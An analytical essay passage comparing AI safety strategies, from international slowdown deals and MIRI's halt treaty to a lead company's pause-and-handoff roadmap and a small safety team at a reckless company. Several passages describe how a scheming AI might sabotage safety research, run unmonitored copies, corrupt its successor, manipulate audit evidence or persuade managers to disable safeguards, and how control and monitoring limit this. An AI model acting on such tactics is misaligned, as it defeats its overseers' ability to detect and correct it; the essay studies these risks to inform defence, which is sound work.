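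The scenario's solution is for each country to build new data centres where its rival could easily reach them. China builds in Canada, and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the deal ended, each country would destroy its own data centres there to stop the other from capturing them. Larsen accepts that building so many makes sense only if three things are true: scaling up quickly has large benefits, the checks on data centres are reliable, and the countries would really destroy them. Even after the data centres were destroyed, people would know how to build the more advanced AIs, because the methods would be public.

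In a comment on the AI Futures Project announcement, someone from Lightcone, whose staff worked on the scenario for months, suggested the opposite approach, in which governments would restrict chips heavily and let algorithms improve. The commenter thought this would in many cases gain 15–30 years by itself. It would leave much less hardware available for a new race, but also fewer chips on which to run AI researchers.

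Another reader objected to publishing the research at all. This reader thought free communication would probably lead someone to discover how to build superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted legal penalties for sharing such ideas. But secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge how risky the AIs are. Another participant also pointed out that if only American and Chinese officials knew of a very efficient method, each government could use it without the other finding out.

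### Is 2040 a recommendation or a forecast?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped to criticise and improve the scenario before its release, finds it hard to tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. thezvi reports this criticism, which Ngo titled "Selective Optimism", and adds that many other readers had the same difficulty. The year 2040, for example, could be a target for building superintelligence, a guess about when people will be ready, or a date the story needed. Ngo suggested removing the dates.

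He would also prefer a slower handoff. According to thezvi, so would the scenario's team, and Larsen points readers to a supplement that separates the hopeful parts from the realistic ones. Astral Codex Ten explains that superintelligence follows so soon after the 2040 handover only to keep the story moving, and that if trustworthy AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them that long. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* counts Ngo's and Davidson's criticisms among the constructive ones.

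That answers most of Ngo's complaint about speed, at least for the time after AIs have earned trust. Waiting longer before that point has a cost, because control then has to work for longer. Suppose there were a 2% chance each year that it failed disastrously, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance of at least one disaster would be

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10% over five years, and 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% over ten.

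The yearly risk might fall as developers learned more, and a handoff to misaligned AIs could be far worse than waiting a few more years. But a slower handoff is clearly safer only if control keeps working well in the meantime.

### Slow down, or stop?

Nate Soares of MIRI calls AI 2040 the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he doubts that Plan A would work. He expects humans who work with AIs on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is probably that nobody should try to reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and he doubts people would listen to it.

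This is a difficult objection for a plan based on control, which can stop an AI from escaping but can't correct a mistaken theory. An AI could be trying its best to help and still be wrong. *A short summary of AI 2040* expresses part of this worry when it describes the most concerning failure as a harmful AI design getting past all the safeguards. The scenario's plan gives many independent groups several years to find such a mistake, which should help unless all the groups make the same one.

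Soares puts more hope in Plan S. In the scenario's version, governments track most AI chips, check that nobody is using them for large training runs and ban research into better algorithms. People keep using the AIs they already have. Research becomes as taboo as human cloning, and progress slows to at most a tenth of its former speed. In one reply to readers, the AI Futures Project says Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". Plan S is also simpler, so well-meaning regulators who lack expertise have fewer ways to get it wrong.

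The team recommends Plan A mainly because it thinks that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within about ten years. It cites the START nuclear arms treaties, which collapsed after thirty years. During a halt, researchers would have only weaker AIs to study and work with, so they would probably have made less progress on safety by the time the race resumed. The choice depends on whether the deal would last and whether more capable AIs would improve safety more than they would add to the danger.

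Plan A has a similar weakness. Its agreement has to last from 2029 to 2040, and longer if alignment turns out to be hard. If governments would abandon a halt within ten years, they might also abandon a pause that has no end date. The best reply is that Plan A gives them more reason to stay, since they share in enormous economic growth while they wait. In the story, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto cites, seriously doubts that such a year is realistic. With ordinary growth, the two plans would be closer in stability than Plan A suggests.

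Soares sees some value in trying Plan A. He thinks that if people were especially competent and lucky, they might notice the warning signs along the way and switch to Plan S.

His colleagues at MIRI have a more detailed proposal for stopping. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades. The treaty would ban training an AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that several models had already passed by 2025. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

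Where Plan A's developers would publish their research, Scher and colleagues would ban the parts of it that lead towards superintelligence. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After n years, an AI that once needed 10²⁴ operations would need only

10²⁴ ÷ 3ⁿ

At that rate, the computing power needed to train an AI at the prohibited limit would fall below 10²², where developers need no approval, in a little over four years. After ten years, developers could build the same AI with about 1/59,000 of the original computing power. A limit on training runs therefore can't last for decades unless governments also slow the research or keep lowering the limit. Plan A has the same problem, but it needs its limits to work for a shorter time.

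Scher and colleagues would also halt AI development earlier than Plan A would, before anyone builds an AI that could automate AI research. They want to stop then because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once such a model exists, governments would have to restrict how people use it as well as how they train new ones. Under Plan A, governments would let developers build such AIs and use them with control measures in place.

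The treaty's drafters think early human-level AIs are unlikely to be aligned, and that developers are unlikely to be able to control them and still get useful work out of them. They say it would be hard to justify confidence that at least one of these will happen. They also doubt that such AIs could solve alignment quickly. Before lifting the restrictions, they would look for things like an alignment field with years of successes and an established consensus that its methods work for superintelligence.

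Redwood's case for control directly addresses part of this, because it rests on tests that developers can run before they rely on an AI. If red teams kept finding ways for expert-level AIs to cause a catastrophe, that would support MIRI's position. Both proposals begin by locating the world's AI chips and stopping large training runs, so governments could take those steps now and settle this disagreement later, as long as they settled it before letting anyone train a more capable model.

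## What would a cautious leading company do with a lead of months?

A company acting alone can't make its rivals slow down, but if it is ahead, it can stop for a while without losing first place. Plan C, which Greenblatt and Larsen developed in the alignment roadmap that accompanies AI 2040, is a proposal for using that time.

In this scenario, a responsible company is in the lead, and a rival, American or foreign, will overtake it within 1 to 12 months. The company's leaders will make large sacrifices to prevent an AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months. But they are still in a race, so they lean towards carrying on by default and would accept a large risk of AI takeover for a better chance of winning.

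The company can't simply wait until its AIs are safe, because exogenous risk (danger from outside the project, such as a rival's misaligned AI) grows as rivals catch up. Under Plan C, the company will therefore sometimes go ahead even though its own AIs pose a substantial risk, and without knowing very precisely how large that risk is.

Greenblatt and Larsen write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of the plan, which is consistent with Lifland's estimate that Plan C has a 40% chance of avoiding one. They still recommend the plan as a good use of limited resources, and they expect real companies to do something much less reasonable. They call the roadmap a very rough draft, more like internal research notes, so its numbers are best read as first guesses.

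### From preparation to handoff

The roadmap has four phases. In the summer of 2026, Greenblatt and Larsen thought the preparation phase had already begun. In this phase, AIs are too weak to be a major danger by themselves or to transform safety research. The company builds the tests and safeguards it will need later. The phase ends when AIs speed up the labour of AI research about threefold, or when they can do nearly all the work of a fairly senior research engineer, as that job was in early 2025.

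The next stage is "mitigation and elicitation". The AIs are capable enough that a schemer could do serious damage, but they can also greatly speed up safety research. Mitigation mostly means control, and elicitation means getting an AI to do the best work it can.

Elicitation would be a problem even if no AI were scheming. Training works best where people can check the results, as in programming, and much safety research is hard to check. An AI that has learned to get high scores from its graders may produce an argument about alignment that sounds deep but is wrong. Greenblatt and Larsen expect AIs to be worse at this kind of safety research than at ordinary AI research unless the company makes a special effort.

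A scheming AI could harm the company even without escaping. It might sabotage safety research so that the company later hands everything over to AIs that have tricked it. It might gain influence over managers and persuade them to turn off the safeguards. Or it might run unmonitored copies of itself on the company's own computers, where it could try to corrupt the next model. Greenblatt and Larsen prioritize preventing this because these copies would help an AI carry out almost any of its other plans.

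If the company catches one of its AIs scheming, Greenblatt and Larsen think it should reconsider how it uses its AIs and inform the public. They also think it should keep records good enough to convince a suspicious rival that nobody staged the incident, and use the evidence to push for Plan A. In 2024 Shlegeris and Greenblatt hoped that such a discovery would make a company far more likely to shut the AI down. The roadmap is more pessimistic, and says the company has to be ready for a world where it keeps catching its AIs and keeps using them anyway, because the government isn't convinced or can't organise a slowdown.

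In the third phase, the pause, the company stops raising its AIs' general capability. By default, it does this when they reach Min-H. It then uses most of its remaining lead to make them trustworthy and competent enough for handoff. It may still improve particular skills that safety work needs, such as reasoning about confusing questions with no clear test of success.

After handoff, the AIs manage the situation, so the people in the company no longer need their own strategy. The AIs still have to keep anyone else from building a misaligned superintelligence. If they find an alignment method that requires few resources, they can give it to rivals. If it requires many, racing rivals won't use it, and the AIs must stay ahead of them, get governments to regulate them, or sabotage them. Greenblatt and Larsen include a company taking over the world as a possibility, which would prevent a takeover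 by misaligned AI, though few people outside the company would call it a success.

### Why stop at Min-H?

A company with a fixed lead has to decide when to pause and use it. If it pauses later, its AI assistants will be more capable, but also more dangerous and harder to control. Pausing at Min-H, where the AIs are just capable enough to do all the work that handoff requires, gives the company most of the benefit of waiting without building anything stronger than it needs. This argument assumes that control keeps the risk fairly low on the way to Min-H.

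In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gives further reasons to hand off to AIs only slightly more capable than the minimum needed. He thinks less capable AIs are less likely to be schemers. People can also check their work more easily, and it matters less if somebody steals or misuses them.

Greenblatt mostly dismisses the objection that smarter AIs would finish the job sooner, because even AIs no more capable than top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people. As under Plan A, the slow part is the human work, which he expects to take at least a few months. Suppose humans need four months before handoff, and the AIs then have work that would take people 20 months. AIs that work 20 times as fast as people would finish it in one month, for a total of five months. AIs that work 500 times as fast would finish it in about a day, for a total of just over four months. The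 company would save less than a month by using the much more dangerous AIs, and it might need longer than that to train and check them.

Greenblatt also worries that companies may like the argument that "more capable AIs will help us with safety" because they wanted more capable AIs anyway. He and Larsen expect companies to raise capabilities too fast and hand off to AIs too late. Handing over power feels more frightening than training a slightly better model, so they expect that nobody will decide to do it, and that AIs will end up in charge because people can no longer follow what is happening. According to the roadmap, a deliberate handoff would be safer.

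All this is harder if Max-C lies below Min-H, though Greenblatt and Larsen tentatively expect it to be higher. If it is lower, the company has to choose between stopping at Max-C and going on to Min-H without reliable control. They think going on is probably less risky overall under Plan C, because it leaves more time to prepare a safe handoff with AIs that can really help.

That is a large concession for a plan that starts from control, because the company can then only hope that its AIs aren't scheming. As a last resort, Greenblatt and Larsen even discuss giving up control well before Min-H, so that the company can put more resources into preparing for handoff. They reason that a company about to hand everything to its AIs is already relying on them not being schemers, so in a desperate situation it might start relying on that sooner.

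A company with an unusually long lead can pause before Min-H and still have enough time left when it gets there. A company with poor security may also have a reason to slow down early. If China advances mainly by using stolen American models and methods, slowing the American company also slows China, so the company loses almost none of its lead.

Going beyond Min-H before handoff would make sense if the research were limited by the AIs' ability rather than by human understanding, and if control still worked. It would also make sense if researchers found a method that reliably prevented scheming in stronger AIs but still had other work to finish. Greenblatt and Larsen think both cases are unlikely.

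### How much safety work fits into the lead?

The company can't use its whole lead for the pause, because AIs that take over the work on the day a rival catches up would have no time to deal with that rival. Greenblatt guesses that AIs with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as one month, though he puts a question mark after the figure. The company also needs to keep some of its lead in reserve, because it may have misjudged how far behind its rivals are.

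The work done in the pause is then roughly

safety work = (lead − time kept for the AIs − slack) × speed-up from AI labour × (1 − share lost to control)

Take a company with a six-month lead that keeps one month for the AIs and one as slack. Assume that AI labour makes safety work ten times as fast, and that control costs 30% of this gain because people and monitors have to check what the AIs do. These figures are only an illustration. The company gets

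(6 − 1 − 1) × 10 × (1 − 0.3) = 28 months

of safety work at its old pace, in a pause of four months.

If the company's lead is one month and the AIs need a month after handoff, the company has to hand off at once and can do no work in a pause. It could instead divide the month in the same proportions as before, with 20 days for the pause, five for the AIs and five as slack. It would then get about 4.7 months of work, but the AIs would have five days to deal with the rest of the world.

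| Lead | Kept for the AIs | Slack | Pause | Safety work done in the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 month | 1 month | 10 months | 70 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 1 month | 4 months | 28 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | 7 months |
| 1 month | 1 month | None | None | None |
| 1 month, same proportions | 5 days | 5 days | 20 days | About 4.7 months |

Compared with a six-month lead, a twelve-month lead allows two and a half times as much work and a three-month lead only a quarter as much, because the first two months go to other uses. Plan C therefore covers very different situations, and a company near the bottom of its range is in almost the same position as one that never pauses.

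Is tenfold reasonable? Larsen's 80% range for how much Min-H AIs would speed up AI research labour is 5 to 100 times, and he is quite uncertain even about that. Safety research probably speeds up less, because people find it harder to check. In one of the roadmap's estimates the relation is

speed-up of safety research = (speed-up of AI research)^0.6

By this formula, a tenfold gain in safety research requires about a 46-fold gain in AI research, which is within Larsen's range. Across that range, the safety gain runs from only 2.6-fold to nearly 16-fold, and the four-month pause gives about 7 to 44 months of work. These figures may be too high, since safety research might fall further behind AI research as the AIs improve.

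The calculation also assumes that AIs can speed up all safety work. If people have to do a quarter of it themselves at their ordinary speed, taking turns with the AIs, each month's worth of work takes 0.25 + 0.75 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.36 months. The four-month pause then yields about 11 months of work instead of 28. To raise that total much, the company would have to find ways for people to check and understand research faster.

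Control takes 12 of the 40 months the company could otherwise have had. If the AIs are honest, this is a real loss. If they are sabotaging the research, 40 months without control could do more harm than good, because the company might become convinced that it was safe to hand off to a scheming AI.

Even 28 months may not be enough. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months. A four-month pause may itself be optimistic, since Lifland's estimates give Plan C only about five weeks more than an outright race. The company also will not know its lead exactly. If it plans for a six-month lead but has only four months, its rival catches up on the last day of the pause.

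### Other ways out

Plan C ends in handoff by default, but Greenblatt and Larsen consider other endings in case alignment looks too hard. In those cases, the company might keep improving its AIs up to Max-C, since it would not be planning to trust them.

The company could let itself be overtaken. It would permanently stop raising capabilities, put everything into safety, and give the results to whichever company ended up handing off. This would also show governments and rivals that it meant its warnings, since few companies give up first place without a serious reason. But the rivals might not use its methods, or might use them badly. Greenblatt and Larsen point out that a leading company has a selfish reason to believe its rivals would do worse, and should be careful about relying on that belief. They think chief executives would almost certainly refuse to step aside, but they also find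 it quite plausible that doing so will seem obviously right in hindsight.

Another possibility is whole brain emulation, in which a computer runs a working copy of a human brain. Emulated people could think as fast as AIs and manage the situation without having to trust them. The roadmap gives a very low-confidence guess that this would take three to five years of work by powerful AIs and perhaps trillions of dollars, but Plan C allows only months. Greenblatt and Larsen consider emulation very hard to achieve under Plan B and almost hopeless under Plan C.

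The third way is to use AI labour to get more time from governments. AIs could design better ways to check compliance with an international agreement, help governments stop dangerous technology from spreading, or demonstrate risks so clearly that officials became willing to act. By the earlier figures, if the company moved a quarter of its AI labour from safety research to this effort, it would lose 7 of its 28 months of work. It would make up the loss if the effort lengthened the pause by about 40 days. That might be a good trade, and a successful agreement could turn Plan C into Plan A.

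But AIs may not be very useful for much of this until they are well beyond the level at which the second phase begins, which would leave governments little time to respond. Governments can also fail to act on good evidence.

### What the companies have published

No leading company has published a plan quite like the roadmap, but Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published much of what would go into one. DeepMind's April 2025 paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to try to train an aligned model, with better oversight during training. The second is to use monitoring and limits on access to make it hard for a misaligned model to do harm.

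Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, call that paper the best place to read their team's overall vision. Since that paper, they have added an AI Control Roadmap, which develops the second line of defence. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), the roadmap treats AI agents as possible rogue insiders and allows for the possibility that nobody will ever fully solve alignment.

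Shah and Farquhar have also become more willing to work on the alignment of current Gemini models, partly because near-future versions might drive AI research, in which case their alignment would matter directly. Greenblatt and Larsen think similarly about the second phase.

The two DeepMind documents are mainly about which research to do. Greenblatt and Larsen add a time budget, which includes a stopping point and a reserve. Even after doing all the research it describes, DeepMind could still have to decide whether to stop with a rival three months behind.

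Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes an approach closer to trial and error. Anthropic would train a model to be helpful and honest, then audit it in many ways, including by looking at its internal workings. If an audit turned up a sign of misalignment, researchers would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. Once a model passed, Anthropic would start using it under monitoring, and look for causes again if new warning signs appeared. If the attempts kept failing in the same way, the company would change its plans and explain as well as it could why alignment looked so hard.

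Control and bumpers share some safeguards, but a company using control assumes the worst about its model, while one using bumpers gathers evidence about how aligned the model is. It can then add safeguards where the evidence shows they are needed. Anthropic is betting that existing methods can probably produce an aligned model of about human ability, and that half a dozen good tests would detect a misaligned one.

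The weakness is that a company that keeps trying until something passes may end up with a model that is good at passing. Let p be the share of attempts that produce an aligned model, and m the chance that a misaligned one gets through all the tests. If aligned models always pass, the chance that the first model to pass is misaligned is

(1 − p) × m ÷ (p + (1 − p) × m)

Suppose there are six independent tests and each misses half of the misaligned models, so that m = 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, a model that passes all six tests has about a 1.5% chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in a hundred produces an aligned model, that chance is about 61%. How much a pass should reassure the company therefore depends on how often its attempts succeed, which it doesn't know. The number of failures gives it a clue, since it would need about two attempts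 on average to get a pass in the first case and 39 in the second.

It would also run out of time, because 39 attempts at three weeks each take more than two years. Anthropic recognises that its approach works only if competitors and regulators give developers as long as they need. It also expects the approach to start failing once AIs are much better than humans at reasoning, and hopes that AIs of roughly human ability will have sped up safety research by then. Like Plan C, the approach needs time while AIs are at about the level of human experts, but it doesn't include a way to get that time.

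*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic's old safety policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of both Anthropic and DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. Plan C assumes that the leading company believes it can slow down alone, at least for a few months.

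The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to follow the stricter industry-wide recommendations only in certain cases that depend on its competitors.

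This is a good argument against an indefinite pause, but a much weaker one against Plan C, where the company resumes work before anyone overtakes it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reads the new policy as committing Anthropic to strict safety only when it is in the lead, and complains that the company could change its mind even then. If that reading is right, the policy leaves room for Plan C when Anthropic is ahead, which is the one situation the plan is meant for. Anthropic would still decide for itself whether it was far enough ahead.

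The two sets of measures differ most where Plan C would most need them. One of the policy's thresholds covers AIs that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that seem to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Past that point, Anthropic thinks every leading developer should make a strong argument that its AIs have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and should allow for the possibility that the AIs have manipulated the evidence.

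Anthropic plans to keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports that an outside expert has reviewed. It also planned ambitious research projects on security, and had launched them by April 2026. A company following Plan C would want all of these. But Anthropic could do all of them and still lack a strong argument that its AIs are safe, and it has not promised to stop if that happens.

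## What could a small safety team do inside a reckless company?

Plan D is for people who are worried about AI takeover but work at a company that won't slow down. According to the estimates published with AI 2040, an outright race is more likely than any of the plans above it, so someone may well have to carry out Plan D.

Shlegeris described this situation in *Ten people on the inside*, eight months before the plans were given letters. His imaginary company occasionally talks about the dangers of AGI but doesn't take misalignment very seriously, and perhaps takes scheming least seriously of all. Ten of its employees do take these risks seriously. Like many start-ups, the company mostly lets people choose what they work on. But the ten have very little political capital, and they keep their jobs only while it is easier for the company to put up with them than to fire them.

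### What the ten would work on

Shlegeris thinks the ten people have basically the same options as a responsible company. Besides gathering evidence of risk to build political will, they can add safety measures that make the company's AIs less likely to escape or cause other big problems. They can also do alignment research aimed at producing a model they are as comfortable as possible deferring to.

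Under Plan C, the leaders delay handoff until they think a model is fit for it. The ten employees don't make that decision, and in a race some model may end up in charge whether or not it is ready. Research that makes that model somewhat more trustworthy is therefore worth doing, even if the result falls well short of what a careful company would accept.

Gathering evidence may be the hardest of these jobs to do from the inside. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a very irresponsible company might stop its staff from publishing or even starting such work, because the results could hurt its interests. It might also be sceptical of outside research, and the commenter didn't know how to weigh these two problems. Another commenter suggested whistleblowing and anonymous leaks. These could get the evidence out, but if the company traced a leak to the safety team, it might well shut the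 team down and lose the safeguards the team was running. That risk would probably be worth taking to reveal an AI trying to corrupt its successor, but not to reveal one disputed test result.

A third commenter proposed putting some effort into fail-safes, in case the safety measures and the alignment research prove too ambitious. The fail-safes would prevent a few exceptionally bad outcomes without making things go well overall. The commenter wasn't sure whether this was realistic.

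### Why these limits favour control

The team's safety measures have to use few resources and can't disrupt anyone's work. Anything closely tied to other people's work must therefore be very simple, but the team can make its own tools as complicated as it likes.

A small safety team's lack of authority soon limits its alignment research. Making the company's main model more trustworthy requires changing how the company trains it, and the people in charge of training are racing competitors. The safety team can experiment on smaller models and suggest changes, but it can't make the company adopt them.

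A small team can apply control to whatever model the company has already trained. It can build and maintain much of the control system by itself, and may need little from its colleagues beyond access. Shlegeris writes that thinking about the ten employees made him more excited about control techniques that keep most of their complexity within a single team. He thinks many control techniques, though not all, can do this. The need for measures that work on a low budget is also an important reason Redwood studies control.

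One commenter compared control with the work of davidad, a researcher who wants mathematical guarantees that an AI is safe. The commenter had less hope for davidad's approach because of its "safety tax", the extra cost of building or running an AI safely, and preferred control methods that were weaker but cheaper. In the commenter's view, a safety technique counts only if somebody deploys it in time. As a rough formula,

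expected reduction in risk = reduction if the company uses the method × chance that it does

Suppose one method would remove 90% of the risk but has a 5% chance of being used at a careless company, while another would remove only 30% but has a 60% chance of being used. The first reduces the expected risk by 4.5% and the second by 18%. These figures are invented, but they show how a mediocre safeguard could be the better choice for the ten employees, even though a government with six years available should probably prefer the stronger one.

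The team can improve its chances by choosing measures that the company wants for other reasons. One reader gave the example of a safeguard that also catches jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to bypass a model's restrictions. A manager who doesn't believe that models will scheme may still want fewer embarrassing failures in the product.

### How much computing power would they get?

Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten people having 3% of the company's computing power. Greenblatt, who had argued for this figure, explained his reasoning in the comments. A company might have around 1,000 researchers, so an equal share for ten people would be about 1%. He thought they could get more because much of what they wanted to do would be obviously reasonable from several points of view. For example, monitoring how staff use the company's AIs has benefits besides guarding against scheming.

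Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind also started from 1% but lowered it to perhaps 0.3%, partly because a safety team needs less computing power than the people training large models. He also expected the team's work to be less useful to the company than the other researchers' work, since otherwise they would already be doing it. He thought a well-selected group might get about 1%, but saw no reason to assume the ten would be well selected.

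At a company with 100,000 chips, the estimates work out as follows. An equal share among 1,000 researchers would be 100 chips each.

| Share | Whose estimate | Chips for the team | Chips per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Shlegeris and Greenblatt | 3,000 | 300 |
| 1% | Shah, for a well-selected team | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.3% | Shah, for ten typical AGI safety researchers | 300 | 30 |

Another commenter also thought 3% was far too high, and guessed that it was more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team and then withdrawn. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Spread evenly, that would be 5% of the original total each year. Once a company's computing power has grown by more than two thirds, 3% of the new total exceeds that yearly amount. A company that doesn't care about misalignment seems unlikely to give safety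 work more computing power than a company that had set up a team for it.

Shah's estimate therefore seems more realistic, but he didn't think the exact figure mattered much, because a team could do useful safety work with 0.3%. The difference probably matters most for how many jobs the team can do at once. Suppose the company uses 20,000 of its chips to run AIs for its own staff, and checking the AIs' work takes 5% as much computing power as producing it, so checking everything would take 1,000 chips. A team with 3,000 chips could check everything and have 2,000 left for research. A team with 1,000 would have none left for research, and a team with 300 could check only 30% of the work.

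### Would the rest of the company let them do it?

Shah's main objection was that there were "approximately zero useful things" that didn't make anyone's workflow harder, and that Shlegeris and Greenblatt were greatly underestimating how complex a company's production systems are. The commenter who doubted the 3% figure agreed, saying that engineers get a system just about working and move on, so anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

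Shlegeris replied that Shah was relying too much on his experience of Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most. Shlegeris mainly had in mind AIs the company uses internally, where there are no customers to upset. Shah had already said that, as an exception, he could imagine the team reviewing internal AI use after the fact, which would make some people's work harder but probably not by much, especially if the reviews also produced analyses the company found useful.

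So they agree on at least one thing the team could do. Limiting the work to internal use also gives up less than it might seem to. The two threats at the top of Greenblatt and Larsen's list are AIs that corrupt the next generation of models and AIs that sabotage safety research, and both would happen inside the company, where the team could still work on them.

Much would depend on who the ten people were. Shah thought that ten randomly selected AGI safety researchers probably wouldn't accomplish much. Shlegeris agreed that some of the team would need serious hustle and political savvy, which he called atypical among people in AI safety, though not totally absent. Safety researchers at less reckless companies face this problem too. In another discussion, Shah gave the example of deciding how much time to spend networking and building influence so that their safety measures get into production.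 If two of the ten spent all their time on this, the team would have a fifth less labour for building safeguards.

One commenter argued that the team might have great trouble doing even simple, low-effort things, partly because the company might keep information within separate departments. The safety team then couldn't audit risky work itself and would have to find someone in each department to do it. Shah replied that information flows badly by default in any fast-moving organisation with more than 1,000 people, even without a deliberate policy of restricting it. He expected most employees of Anthropic and OpenAI to agree. If he is right, the team can't solve the problem just by winning over a hostile manager. It also has to keep asking busy people what they are doing, which adds a small burden to their work.

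The company might also decide that people who worry about misalignment keep causing problems, and stop hiring them. This gives the team a reason to be selective about what it opposes. If it objects to every model release, it may lose the chance to add a safeguard to the one that matters.

The most worrying possibility on the list is a secret project inside the company. Once AIs can do most of the research, a handful of trusted people might be enough to build superintelligence. The leaders might prefer this because they fear leaks, or because they want to seize power themselves. The ten employees could keep running their safeguards on ordinary internal AIs while the most dangerous work happened in a project they didn't know about. Making few demands and staying unobtrusive wouldn't help them here. They would have to be useful enough for the inner group to want them, or build their safeguards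 into tools that the secret project also used.

### One reckless leader or several reckless equals

Shlegeris considers two versions of the scenario, which call for different kinds of outside help. In one, a single company is clearly ahead and is as irresponsible as he describes. In the other, many companies deploy powerful AIs at about the same time, and at least some of them are this irresponsible.

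If one reckless company is in the lead, the greatest danger comes from its AIs. More responsible companies may be months behind, with less capable and therefore less dangerous AIs. Shlegeris suggests that these companies should perhaps put less effort into reducing the risks from their own AIs and more into safety research that the leading company could import. The ten insiders would then put that research to use.

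Safety research meant for other companies has to meet stricter conditions than research for a company's own use. It has to work on a model that its inventors may never have seen, and a team of ten people with little computing power must be able to install it without bothering their colleagues. A method that requires retraining the model from scratch would be little use to them, however good it was. Tested software with clear instructions might save them months of work.

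A company also can't act on this advice unless it knows it is behind. One reader found it very hard to imagine a company yielding to a leader it considered irresponsible. Companies keep some important information about their AIs private, so a lagging company can't easily be sure that a rival is far ahead, and it can keep believing that it might still win. The reader suggested finding ways for companies to prove their lead without revealing how they got it, perhaps combined with enforceable promises to give way under certain conditions.

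If several companies are at about the same level, safety staff at a reckless one should concentrate on preventing their own company from causing a catastrophe. Shlegeris thinks they should give up on using their company's AIs to produce research for everyone else, because people at the more careful companies can do that with AIs that are just as good.

In this version, it matters a lot how many companies have such a team. Suppose five companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a good safety team halves it. These numbers are only illustrative. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

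- 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% if no company has a team
- 1 − 0.95 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 38% if one company has a team
- 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% if all five have one.

A safety team at one company helps only slightly if four other companies remain dangerous. This supports Shlegeris's wish for every major AI developer to have at least some staff who would work hard on misalignment with a minimal budget. Exportable research also becomes more valuable, because outsiders can develop a method once and offer it to the safety teams at all five companies.

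Shlegeris expects many more concerned people outside such a company than inside it, so he wants outsiders to help the insiders do more. Outsiders recently helped gather evidence about the Hugging Face hack, for example. According to Redwood Research, its chief scientist and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated what OpenAI's agents had done and published a joint report in August 2026. A more reckless company might not cooperate with such an investigation, but insiders could still prepare for one by keeping good records.

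### No power to stop

The ten employees can't pause or slow training. Greenblatt and Larsen write that under Plan D the leading company might be training more capable AIs whatever the safety team does. The team might then have to wait for those AIs before it could finish even basic research on a safe handoff. A company following Plan C would stop at Min-H to do this work, but the team in Plan D has to do it while the AIs keep getting more capable and harder to control.

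Safeguards also go out of date. Suppose the company starts using a new model every eight weeks, and the team needs three weeks to test it and adapt the safeguards. About 38% of the time, the company relies on safeguards the team built for a weaker model. If AIs speed up the research so that a new model arrives every four weeks, the figure rises to 75%. The team could use AI labour to work faster too, but it has far fewer chips than the people building the models.

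Catching an AI misbehaving is also less useful here, because the ten employees can report what they find but somebody else decides whether to shut the AI down. Written safety policies may not help them much. *Have we already lost?* notes that many companies' policies don't mention ending a model's deployment, and that xAI had plausibly already violated its own policy by early 2026. A team at a company like that could prove that a model was dangerous and still have no rule requiring the company to stop deploying it.

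The safeguards can still help. Some can make an attack fail without any decision by management, and an AI that expects to be watched may be less willing to try one. But the team can lower the risk from each model only so far, and it has no say in how soon the next model arrives.

### Should worried staff resign?

Shlegeris believes ten people are much better than zero, which seems to imply that fewer safety staff should quit in protest. When a reader asked whether he meant this, he answered that he had talked to many people who had left leading AI companies because they thought their employer wasn't cautious enough, but that he wouldn't usually call this a protest. Most of them hadn't directly criticised the company afterwards. They had mainly left because they found working there very unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere.

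Shlegeris usually advises safety staff at a reckless company to stay if there are very few of them, although it depends on their skills. One departure from a team of ten removes a tenth of its labour, and possibly the only person who understands some part of the safeguards. He doesn't apply this argument to Anthropic, because he thinks many people there will try to implement reasonable safety techniques, so one more adds much less. It might still make sense to work there on research that other companies could adopt.

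Other commenters disagreed about why people had left OpenAI. One thought that only one or two had quit to protest against poor safety policies, and that they hadn't seen staying as a viable option. Another counted about six who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when they announced that they were leaving. A former OpenAI employee said that the leadership's untrustworthiness had been a significant reason for leaving, but that bad safety policies had not.

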